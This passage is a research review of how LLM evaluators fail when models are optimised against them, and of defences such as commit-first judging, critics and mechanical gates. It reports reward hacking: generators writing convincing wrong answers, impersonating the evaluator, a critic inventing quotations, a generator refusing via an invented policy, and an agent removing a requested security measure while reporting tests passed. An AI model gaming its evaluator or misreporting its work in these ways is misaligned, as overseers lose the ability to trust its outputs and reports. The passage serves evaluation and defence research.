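Picking the most accurate models doesn't necessarily give the best panel either. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and replaced at most two. In all eight tests, some replacement made the panel more diverse and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The removed models ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd. Apparently some of the top models mostly repeated each other's votes. However, the researchers chose the replacements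 using the same items they tested the panels on, so some of the gain is probably luck.

Choosing a group of models for diversity alone is risky. One measure that Kim examined counts how often at least one of two models is wrong. It correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the models' average error rate, so choosing the most "diverse" group by this measure would mostly select bad models. Diversity is more useful among equally good models. When Chen held quality equal, a group of different models did better than repeated answers from one model.

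Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation to 0.20 would give nine evaluators about 3.5 effective votes, and suggests trying specialist training, different architectures or panels that include people. None of the panel studies above tested these options.

### Faults that every evaluator misses

A panel of evaluators can miss many faulty outputs even when the average correlation between their errors is low. In the earlier example, six independent evaluators each missed half of all faulty outputs, but only 1.6% got past all six. Suppose instead that one faulty output in ten has a flaw that no evaluator can detect, while each evaluator still misses half of all faulty outputs. Then 10.7% get past all six, and adding more evaluators can't bring this below 10%. The correlation in this example is only 0.11, which gives the panel 3.9 effective votes, more than any of the LLM panels above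 had by the same formula.

An optimiser would make such faults more common, because it keeps whatever the panel approves. Kohli, Li and colleagues, and Scarinci and colleagues all used fixed sets of items, so no generator adapted to the evaluators. They also asked for short verdicts instead of written critiques. Two evaluators that wrongly reject the same program may still give different reasons.

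The panel's scores can't reveal an error that all its members share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that if every evaluator overrates an answer by two points, the scores are identical to those for an answer that really is two points better. Disagreement between evaluators shows only the errors they don't share, so finding shared errors requires outside evidence, such as a test result.

They also tested panels in a simple form of optimisation, in which a very small model wrote 32 answers to each mathematics question and the evaluators chose one. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the 120 test questions. A panel of five scoring models chose a correct answer for 12 of those 44, and the best single scorer did so for 9, a difference that could easily be chance. The panel overrated its chosen answers less than the single scorer did, but it still chose a wrong answer for almost three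 quarters of those 44 questions.

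## Do evaluators hold up when a model is trained to satisfy them?

Most of the panels in the previous section judged fixed sets of items that had not been adapted to them. Training is a harder test because it changes the generator in whatever way the evaluator rewards. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a July 2026 study by Chenyu Zhou, training raised an evaluator's acceptance rate from 72% to 94% while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

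The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as both generator and evaluator. In each of two iterations, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions from GSM8K. It then scored each of its answers from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct answer, and those scoring 0.5 or more counted as accepted. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the accepted answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

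Zhou checked the model's final answers on 1,319 held-out GSM8K questions against the dataset's answer key, which never appeared in a prompt and played no part in training. Averaged over three runs, acceptance on these questions rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Accuracy also stayed flat in longer runs of five iterations.

After training, the model's wrong answers were more likely to convince even its untrained version. On 128 test questions, the untrained model accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written afterwards. The wrong answers it accepted had become shorter on average, and they were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes. Training could also have made the evaluator more lenient, because the same model wrote and judged the answers.

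In a control experiment, Zhou kept the same questions and training method but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. When the reward was the evaluator's verdict, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy didn't improve. So rewarding the evaluator's approval caused the inflation in acceptance. The control also suggests that such short training couldn't teach the model much mathematics even with perfect feedback, which makes the flat accuracy less striking than the rise in acceptance.

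### Why weak performance exposes a loop

The size of the gap follows from the earlier formula for the observed pass rate, *f* + *q*(1 − *m* − *f*), where *q* is the true accuracy, *f* the wrong-acceptance rate and *m* the wrong-rejection rate. Subtracting *q* leaves

gap = (1 − *q*)*f* − *qm*

Before training, Zhou's evaluator accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of the right ones. With accuracy at 20.9%, the gap was

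0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 ≈ 0.51

Training hardly changed *q* or *m*, but in the first run it raised *f* to 90.6%, which widened the gap to about 0.72.

Since *f* can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − *q*. The table compares this limit, calculated from accuracy before training, with the gap Zhou measured after training. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

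| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, reasoning off | 20.9 | 79.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics, reasoning off | 32.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, reasoning on | 83.6 | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3 | 10.7 | −4.1 |

Zhou presents the ceiling as a falsifiable prediction, but it is mostly arithmetic, since no evaluator can accept more than 100% of answers. The experiments also show how close the gap came to the ceiling when accuracy was low.

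Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the model's reasoning and requiring a short structured reply. This let Zhou vary accuracy while keeping the same kind of questions, but it also means that a gap of more than 70 points isn't typical of normal use.

A model's low accuracy also affects what it learns from. By the figures above, about 72% of the answers the evaluator accepted before training were wrong, so training presumably reinforced mostly wrong answers. If the model had been 84% accurate and the evaluator's error rates the same, only about 12% of accepted answers would have been wrong.

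In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trace a further reason to the training algorithm. They trained a small Qwen model with GRPO against evaluators that had the reference answers. Some of these evaluators still accepted replies that contained no answer, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers planted 14 such tricks in the model's earlier training data so that it would sometimes produce them. They then ran 12 pairs of training runs, and the runs in each pair differed only in the difficulty of the questions. The model learned to exploit the evaluator in 7 of the 12 runs on hard questions, which it had originally solved about 17% of the time, and in none of the runs on easy questions, which it had originally solved 76% of the time.

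GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If the evaluator accepts one answer out of eight, that answer gets a weight of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets about 0.5. On a hard question, an empty reply is often the only accepted answer in its group, so training strongly reinforces empty replies.

A weakness in the evaluator also does no harm if the generator never finds it. For each trick, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the generator produced it by how often the evaluator accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the trick with the highest product was the first to take hold. The evaluator's acceptance rate alone would have identified that trick in only 6 of them. In three runs without planted examples, the generator exploited no weakness within 300 steps.

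In these experiments, an evaluator's accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to whether the generator would exploit it. On hard questions, the generator exploited an evaluator with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but it exploited the model that evaluator was developed from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one.

A generator that starts out fairly accurate isn't safe either, because training can lower its accuracy and so raise the ceiling. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as evaluator. Accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept rising. The generator had learned to add comments that impersonated the evaluator or another participant, and by 60% of the way through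 training nearly all its answers contained them. The reward was the average of eight verdicts on each answer, but averaging didn't help because the evaluator's weakness was systematic.

### Wrong answers that convince other evaluators

To test whether an evaluator from another company would catch errors that the training evaluator misses, Zhou had other models mark the answers that Qwen3-4B wrote before and after training. The last two columns show the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted, which is the factor 1 − *m* − *f* from earlier sections. The figures are percentages or percentage points from the first of three runs.

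| Evaluator | Wrong answers accepted: before | Wrong answers accepted: after | Right minus wrong: before | Right minus wrong: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65.1 | 90.6 | 31.3 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 | 36.0 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 | 37.7 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 | 27.0 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 | 20.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, unanimous | 43.8 | 55.2 | 31.1 | 8.6 |

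Every evaluator accepted more wrong answers after training, although only one had been used in training. Llama differed from the others because about half of its decline came from rejecting more right answers (35%, up from 25%).

The unanimous panel in the last row passed 55% of the wrong answers in this run and an average of 65% over three runs. Most of the failure came from each member accepting so many wrong answers by itself. If their errors had been independent at the same rates, the panel would still have passed 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or about 47%, so correlation added roughly 8 points in this run. A panel with a high effective number of votes could therefore fail in much the same way.

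Zhou then used the panel's unanimous approval as the training reward. On 128 test questions, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. Qwen3-14B, which was not part of the reward, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. These rates are higher than after training against Qwen3-4B alone, although the comparison is rough because the test sets differed in size.

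Outputs that mislead one evaluator can also mislead a much stronger one, including on tasks with no single right answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to imitate the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model. They then used the small models as evaluators to train generators, and gpt-oss-120b scored the generators' outputs. Its scores eventually fell when the small evaluators gave scores without reasoning first, but rose to a very high level when they reasoned first.

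In the second result, a generator based on Llama-3.1-8B won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative writing benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the evaluator. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the generator had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then declare the refusal appropriate. An LLM evaluator that takes no part in training is therefore a weak substitute for a held-out check of true quality.

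### Why counting approvals doesn't solve the problem

Researchers had tried panels of reward models as a defence well before Zhou's study. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used a larger reward model as the measure of true quality. In some experiments they mislabelled 25% of the training examples to imitate disagreement between people.

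They then picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, ranking them by either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the scores. With either rule, they did not see true quality fall as they chose from more answers. With the plain average, it eventually fell when the data contained labelling errors. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the problem, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

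Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real preference data in *Helping or Herding?* and were less optimistic. Their panels worked better when members differed from the start of pretraining (the first, most general stage of training) than when they differed only in later fine-tuning. But all the members shared certain preferences, which training exploited. After training, about half of a chatbot's replies contained lists, compared with 8% of the replies in the preference data, and summaries of online posts doubled in length. Coste and colleagues had added their labelling errors at random, which may partly explain why their panels did so well.

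Zhou gives a mathematical argument for why such panels fail. It assumes that evaluators judge a wrong answer by how plausible it looks, and that greater plausibility never makes any of them less likely to accept it. It also assumes that, among equally plausible wrong answers, the evaluators' verdicts are independent of one another. The argument covers any rule for combining verdicts, such as majority or unanimity, in which unanimous approval means acceptance and an extra approval never turns acceptance into rejection.

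Under these assumptions, making a wrong answer more plausible can never lower its chance of passing. Suppose each of three evaluators accepts 50% of clumsy wrong answers and 95% of convincing ones. A rule requiring all three to accept passes 12.5% of the clumsy answers and 86% of the convincing ones, while a majority vote passes 50% and 99%. The stricter rule lets through fewer wrong answers of both kinds, but a generator that learns to write convincing wrong answers will get most of them past either rule.

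The argument doesn't prove that every panel can be fooled. It guarantees an acceptance rate near 100% only for wrong answers that convince every member almost every time, and Llama still accepted just 57% of the wrong answers after training. A panel that requires a unanimous vote can't accept more wrong answers than its strictest member, although a generator can win a majority vote of three by convincing any two. The argument also fails if one member judges by something other than plausibility, for example by running the code. It therefore depends on the assumption that all the members judge by plausibility, and the evidence for this is that the same wrong answers convinced models from three companies.

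Later attempts to combine evaluators more cleverly have brought modest gains. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical questions, with LLM evaluators marking its answers against rubrics. The model scored 0.307 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, when trained on the average of two evaluators' marks, and 0.339 when trained with the best single evaluator. Leaving out the roughly 5% of answers on which the two evaluators disagreed most raised the score to 0.347.

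The best version scored 0.364, but GPT-4o-mini graded the benchmark and was also a training evaluator in some versions, so its preferences may explain part of the gains. When Afrin and Shihab tested choosing the best of 32 answers, no other way of combining five scores clearly picked better answers than the plain average.

Replacing a weak evaluator with a strong one helped more in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. At regular intervals, they took the rubric criteria for which the generator had just started to earn credit, and measured the share of these credits that three stronger models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training evaluator, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both evaluators made similar kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, such as giving credit when an answer met only half of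 a criterion. The true shares of undeserved credit could be higher, because a credit didn't count as undeserved if even one of the three stronger models wrongly accepted it.

### Committing to an answer first

The remedy that worked in Zhou's experiments was to make the evaluator write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's, and to accept the generator's answer only if the two matched. Telling the evaluator to solve the problem itself and reject when uncertain wasn't enough, because it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. With the written answer and matching rule, wrong acceptances fell to 1.2%, even though the evaluator could see the generator's answer throughout. With Llama as the evaluator, the figure was 3.5%.

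With this rule, a wrong answer passes only if the evaluator gives the same wrong answer. If the evaluator's answer doesn't depend on the generator's, the wrong-acceptance rate can't exceed the evaluator's error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when working independently, so the limit was 7%. The actual rate was lower, presumably because two wrong answers to the same arithmetic problem often differ.

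Zhou attributes the improvement to the commitment alone, but having room to reason may also have helped. The ordinary evaluator had to fit its scores and explanation into 256 tokens. Qwen3-4B solved only 21% of the problems as a generator with its reasoning switched off, so it probably reasoned at much greater length when it solved 93%. The evaluator was therefore far better at the task than the generator, although they were the same model. Most of that advantage would disappear if the generator could reason too.

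#### As a reward, and on code

A stricter version also worked as a training reward. The evaluator solved each problem without seeing the generator's answer, and the generator earned the reward if the two answers matched. Across three runs, the evaluator accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

The remedy was less effective on code. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and an evaluator picked the one it rated highest. When Qwen3-1.7B was its own evaluator, the gap between the evaluator's approval and the hidden test results grew from 20 points for a single program to 59 points for the best of 16. The share of programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

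When Qwen3-8B was the evaluator, requiring it to commit to its own solution before evaluating cut the gap from 38 to 23 points. With Qwen3-1.7B, the same requirement raised the gap from 59 to 64 points, because most of that model's own solutions were wrong.

#### A second model family

Zhou repeated the mathematics training with Gemma-3-12B as both generator and evaluator. In three of the five runs, acceptance rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, acceptance didn't rise. A single run without inflation is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator is safe.

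When Qwen3-4B solved the problems independently and its answers determined the reward, wrong acceptances stayed at about 0.5% in all three runs. Only two of these runs show the remedy preventing inflation, because the third used a random seed that had produced none with the ordinary evaluator.

#### When the evaluator's own answer is wrong

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the remedy with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs in each of 12 rounds, and the two best became the starting point for the next round. Half of each program's score came from tests visible to the loop and half from Claude Opus 4.8, run with the recommended settings of a popular evaluation tool. The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each run scored highly but failed the hidden tests, which did not count towards the score.

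| Task | Ordinary evaluator: run 1 / run 2 | Evaluator commits first: run 1 / run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 / 93 | 0 / 0 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 / 41 | 50 / 75 |

On the first task, the faulty programs merged intervals that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary evaluator described the line that caused this and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. Committing first eliminated the problem. On the second task, Opus's own solution wrongly accepted badly formed durations, so faulty programs could score well by agreeing with it. In one run, the final programs scored exactly the same on the hidden tests as Opus's faulty solution.

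Gozel suggests having the evaluator solve the task a few times beforehand and running hidden tests on its solutions. This check gave a clear warning on the duration task, where Opus failed all three attempts. But Opus also failed two out of three attempts at the interval task, where the remedy worked perfectly. Opus may have been lucky in the solutions it committed to, and another run could have gone badly. The much cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task every time, and as an ordinary evaluator it gave high scores to only 4 faulty programs out of 96.

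Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, also examined the default settings of eight widely used evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 relevant configurations made the evaluator commit to its own answer before seeing the generator's. Nine used a weaker instruction, telling the evaluator to work through the problem when it could already see the generator's answer.

Zhou's version is also limited to tasks where software can check whether two answers match. This is easy for numbers and harder for programs. An essay or a web page has no single right version for an evaluator to commit to.

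### Training a critic against the generator

Kenton and colleagues tried a defence that doesn't rely on the evaluator being good at the task. Their evaluator solved about 66% of the mathematics problems by itself, and the generator soon did better than that. They trained the generator's model to also act as a critic and argue that the generator's answer is wrong. The evaluator read both the answer and the critique before deciding. The two rewards summed to 1, so if the generator got 0.75, the critic got 0.25.

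With the critic, the evaluator's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key. Accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling. The critic apparently had to learn along with the generator, since a fixed critic gave results similar to or worse than no critic in early experiments.

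One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded when the evaluator rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Against a deliberately weakened evaluator, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question. In early experiments without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers capped critiques at between 50 and 150 words. They expect a critic to exploit the evaluator unless its designers restrict it with limits like this one, and note that a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

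## Which checks keep a flawed evaluator from deciding the outcome?

Kenton and colleagues limited the length of their critic's arguments because long ones won almost every time. Software can enforce such a limit no matter how persuasive the critic is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a September 2026 field report by the engineer Vansh Wahi, applies the same idea to whole optimisation loops. Its central proposal is that simple mechanical checks should be able to overrule an LLM evaluator, and never the other way round.

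Wahi ran automated prompt optimisation in production for several months, using ten suites (sets of test cases). In nine suites, an LLM reviewed contracts and compliance documents, and an optimiser rewrote the LLM's prompt to raise its score. In the tenth, which covered code quality, the optimiser rewrote an evaluator's prompt to bring the evaluator's scores closer to reference scores.

Wahi counts eleven ways in which the feedback went wrong, although the list has twelve entries, and sorts them into four classes.

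| Source of the error | Example |
|---|---|
| The evaluator's judgement | It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that never released memory. An expert gave it 1. |
| The scoring software | It crashed on correct answers because they arrived as a list, so they could score zero. |
| The reference answers | One case required the model to report a full stop as a fatal violation. |
| Reward hacking | The optimiser learned the evaluator's favourite phrases. |

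A better evaluator would not have fixed the second and third classes.

### Three failures, step by step

The first failure happened in an early prototype of the code-quality loop. The prototype measured success by mean error, the average distance between the evaluator's scores and the reference scores on a five-point scale.

1. The optimiser replaced the evaluator's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder.
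2. Without a rubric, the evaluator wrote ordinary prose that contained none of the expected scores.
3. The software that reads the scores failed to find any and silently substituted a 3 each time.
4. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the empty prompt.

A constant score can have a lower mean error than an evaluator that ranks programs roughly correctly. Suppose the reference scores for four programs are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the evaluator gives them 3, 4, 5 and 5. Its mean error is 1.25. Giving every program a 3 has a mean error of only 0.5, but doesn't show which program is better. Counting unreadable replies would have exposed the problem immediately.

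The second failure began with a bug in the software that turned human feedback into reference labels. The software labelled a clause compliant whenever the record lacked a certain piece of text, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement was labelled "compliant" although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The model correctly reported the missing clauses, but the evaluator followed the label and marked this as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt to fix the supposed false alarm. A more accurate evaluator would have given the same verdict, because the error was in the label.

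In the third failure, an evaluator compared the model's explanations with those of human reviewers and weighted certain keywords heavily. The optimiser produced an instruction for the model to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of those words. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model's precision in finding defects did not change. The original 23.1% may have been too low, though, because Wahi also found that an evaluator had rejected a correct explanation for lacking an expected phrase. Some of the gain could therefore have come from explanations that already deserved to pass.

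Leaked answers caused the largest errors. On a suite of 47 contract cases, the model scored 100% in runs where it could reach stored answers and 68.1% in a clean rerun.

### Six attempts to repair the evaluator

Wahi also tried to improve the code-quality evaluator itself. The table shows how many of 54 code directories received exactly the reference score.

| Round | Change to the evaluator's prompt | Exact matches | Mean error |
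|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added reasoning and checking steps | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a second kind of leak | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of changes to the rubric's content did not help. In round 6, the rubric stayed the same, but the evaluator had to write its reasons before its score. An LLM generates text in order, so reasons written after the score can only justify it.

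The table shows a small improvement. Round 6 matched the reference scores on five more directories than round 5, the worst round, and on only three more than the original prompt. The reference scores are also a weak standard, because senior engineers scored 15 of the directories and a model tuned to agree with them scored the other 39.

In an earlier result, a prompt tuned on 15 directories matched the scores for 80% of them but only 51.9% of all 54. If the 54 include those 15, the prompt matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%). Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning that the prompt had adapted to the cases used to tune it. The engineers apparently scored the 15 directories themselves, so the switch from human to model-made labels could also have contributed.

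*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) offers some independent support for making evaluators reason before they judge. Evaluators that gave only a verdict were generally less consistent on easy comparisons than those that explained their reasoning first. On hard comparisons, removing the explanation often made weaker models much worse, while a few of the best stayed stable or improved slightly. Asking for reasons first seems worth doing because it takes almost no extra effort, but it is a weaker requirement than having the evaluator commit to its own solution, the remedy that Zhou and Gozel tested.

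### Rules that the evaluator can't overrule

In Wahi's redesigned system, PROCTOR, the LLMs can propose changes to the prompt but cannot apply them. One LLM diagnoses the failures, a second drafts a change, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the draft. None of them has tools or access to files. A separate orchestrator runs the tests and applies approved changes.

Let *S* be the current prompt and *p* the proposed change. The orchestrator applies *p* only if

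*M*(*p*) = 1 and *T*(*p*) = 1

and keeps it only if

*R*(*S* with *p*) ≥ *R*(*S*)

*M*(*p*) is 1 if the change passes every mechanical check, and *T*(*p*) is 1 if the Teacher approves it. *R* is the pass rate on the training cases. A change that fails a mechanical check therefore goes no further, even if the Teacher approves it.

The mechanical checks limit each change to one new example and, normally, two edited instructions. They also reject instructions for the model to read files or run commands, and any change to the required output format. The checks that need the least compute run first. In one run on 100 cases, diagnosing, drafting and reviewing a change used about 15,000 tokens, while running the test suite used about 45 million.

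These rules would probably have stopped the empty prompt, because that prompt changed the output format. They are much less reliable against the other two failures. Deleting the tax rules raised agreement with the faulty label, so *R* would have gone up. Keyword-stuffed explanations also raise *R*, because an LLM evaluator decides whether explanations pass. An LLM evaluator also decides every case in two of the contract suites, so the final gate is only partly mechanical. In both failures, the Teacher would have had to notice the problem by reading the change.

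#### Held-out and planted cases

PROCTOR also sets some cases aside at the start and never shows them to the LLMs that diagnose, draft and review. If the training score rises and the score on these held-out cases doesn't, the orchestrator records a warning but can still keep the change. *Regimes* (2026) describes a stricter loop, which rejects any change that lowers the score on its held-out cases.

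Seven of Wahi's ten suites lack this protection because they have fewer than 20 cases, and PROCTOR holds none back from suites that small. The best evidence comes from the suite of 100, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence. But the held-out gain is only two of the 19 cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by one case.

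The last defence is a test case that a model can pass only with leaked answers, such as the one that required a report about a full stop. That case was an accident, but it revealed the leak because every run with leaked answers passed it. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This can reveal leaks that nobody anticipated. Planted cases should presumably stay out of the optimiser's feedback, though, because otherwise the optimiser will try to write a rule that passes them.

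*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) built whole benchmarks on the same principle, using programming tasks whose tests contradict their descriptions. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave such tasks to current models. An LLM evaluator recognised all 55 illegitimate passes, while fixed rules recognised only 27, so mechanical checks aren't always better than LLM evaluators at detecting such passes.

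#### Thirteen rejections

Over about fifty rounds of optimisation, Wahi recorded 13 occasions on which the gates rejected or reversed a change.

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the model to use tools | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| The model passed an impossible case | 1 |

The Teacher's approval was not enough, because it had approved all six changes that were later reversed, including one that cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. But any loop that rejects changes that lower the score would have reversed them too.

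Several of the other changes are weak evidence that the new gates work. The two with too many examples arose because the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples while the mechanical check allowed one. The placeholder is the empty prompt from the early prototype, which, according to the report, only a human audit caught. The impossible case that exposed the leak was there by accident. A newly designed check clearly stopped the remaining three changes, but nobody knows how much harm they would have done.

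Wahi lists three failures as having no mechanical remedy, including treating a trivial fault as worse than a serious one and rejecting a valid explanation because it uses different words. Excessive leniency has only a partial remedy, whose effect Wahi has not measured. The optimiser can also mislead the Teacher, because it gets up to three attempts and retains the Teacher's earlier objections.

The three failures described in detail are convincing examples of what can go wrong, but the evidence that PROCTOR prevents such failures is much weaker. It comes from one author and one set of systems, all using a single model family, and the pass rates come from single runs. Wahi also doesn't compare PROCTOR with the same loop without its gates, so we can't tell how much the gates improved the final prompts.

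### Mechanical gates against LLM evaluators

*Local-First RSI* (Wang and Kong, 2026) made a comparison of this kind on a small artificial task. A model condensed texts and scored up to 2 points, depending on how many required markers and rules it kept. The researchers tested two gates on several rewritten prompts. One prompt was a real improvement. The rest were decoys that produced text designed to please an evaluator, for example through flattery, without doing the task much better.

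The mechanical gate counted the surviving items and kept a prompt only if the improvement was statistically significant. The other gate used Qwen3-32B, an open model, to score the condensed texts from 0 to 10. Across three runs, the LLM gate kept 8 of 11 decoys and never kept the real improvement, while the mechanical gate rejected every decoy and kept the real improvement every time. In the first run, the real improvement raised the true score by 1.07 but lowered the LLM's score by 0.07.

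The mechanical gate had an advantage because it used the same measure that defined a real improvement. The LLM evaluator was also fairly small, and the three runs reused the same improvement and some of the same decoys. The result shows how badly an LLM gate can do when a reliable measure is available, but it provides little evidence about tasks that lack one.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) used a stronger evaluator and a more open-ended task. An agent edited a website to increase sign-ups, and a simulator it could not access calculated how many visitors would sign up. The agent reported an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups did not rise in 56% of them.

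The LLM evaluator in this study could read the agent's summary, the full site, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt included an instruction to demand evidence and a warning that decorative additions might reduce sign-ups. Still, 44% of the changes it accepted lowered sign-ups, and it rejected 38% of the changes that raised them. It stopped wrongly accepting changes when the researchers used a task whose success was visible in the output itself, so the main problem was missing information rather than poor judgement.

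Park and Choi also tested whether the simulator helped by rejecting bad changes or by giving the agent feedback on its performance. Sign-ups averaged 113.0 when the agent received the simulator's numbers and 110.0 when it received only a pass-or-fail result. In this small pilot, most of the benefit seems to have come from rejecting bad changes. Similarly, Stechly and colleagues found that a sound verifier helped GPT-4 even when the only feedback was that an answer was wrong.

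Here too the gate and the final measure were the same. The simulator used a formula based on features such as page size and the number of steps. Real visitors might behave differently, so a loop could satisfy the gate perfectly and still produce a website that people dislike.

Tests of code can also accept wrong solutions. Shen and colleagues judged most of the Django patches in their study to be wrong, although all of them had passed the official tests. A test can even contradict the task description. In one case from *SpecGuard* (2026), an agent removed a security measure that the task had requested and reported that every test passed. *SpecGuard* translates the description and the tests into formal statements, then uses the proof checker Lean to prove that no program can satisfy both. This can reveal a faulty task before any agent works on it, provided the translation is right.

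Melcer and colleagues' mixed results showed that wrong answers in a validation set don't always do measurable harm. But a fault in a mechanical gate is systematic, because the gate repeats the same error every time.

### How strict should the gate be?

Wahi's rule keeps a change when the score stays the same. That can be useful, for example when a change shortens a prompt, but on a small suite it lets harmful changes through. Suppose a change breaks 5% of all possible cases and fixes none. The chance that a suite of 17 random cases contains none of the broken ones is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%, and the rule would then keep the change. With 81 training cases, the chance falls to about 2%.

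A rule that requires a higher score rejects any change that leaves the score the same. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate that rejects such ties and that the improving system can't edit. On a small model, the paper's self-improvement loop raised held-out accuracy from 20% to 70%.

Accepting only changes that raise the score doesn't remove the problem of noise. In *PACE* (2026), 30% to 100% of the changes accepted by an ordinary keep-if-better rule brought no improvement or did harm when tested on a much larger set of questions. Hu and Tang found that rules requiring stronger evidence didn't improve whole runs. When they accepted only statistically significant gains, small Qwen models classifying questions ended 7.4 and 12.3 points lower than under the ordinary rule, because the stricter rule rejected too many real improvements.

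A poorly designed test can stop an optimisation loop from making any progress. Wang and Kong's first versions went through 30 rounds without accepting a new prompt, partly because they pooled scores from easy and hard tasks, so differences between tasks hid the differences between prompts. The loop began to improve after they made the score finer-grained and compared the old and new prompts on the same tasks. In the later experiments, seven of nine runs raised the score from about 0.65 to between 1.6 and 2.0.

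An optimisation loop's recorded scores overstate its progress, whichever selection rule it uses. *Parthenon Law* (2026) describes a legal agent whose accuracy on ten difficult tasks rose from 45.3% to 55.8% under a rule that kept only the best version so far. Accuracy varied by several points from one version to the next, so part of the gain may be luck.

Testing prompts on a small set of questions that the loop never used for selection can correct exaggerated gains. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest prompts on 64 such questions, which removed the average exaggeration and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. This check took about a tenth of the evaluation budget of a loop with 16 selection questions. The remaining error is still as large as many real gains, and detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

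### Evaluators that run tests and look things up

When no complete mechanical test exists, an evaluator can gather some evidence of its own. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 516 recorded attempts at 155 tasks, which involved searching the web, changing files and databases, or editing office documents. The evaluator judged whether each attempt had succeeded. In one condition it could only read the record, and in the other it could search the web or inspect the resulting files, databases and documents.

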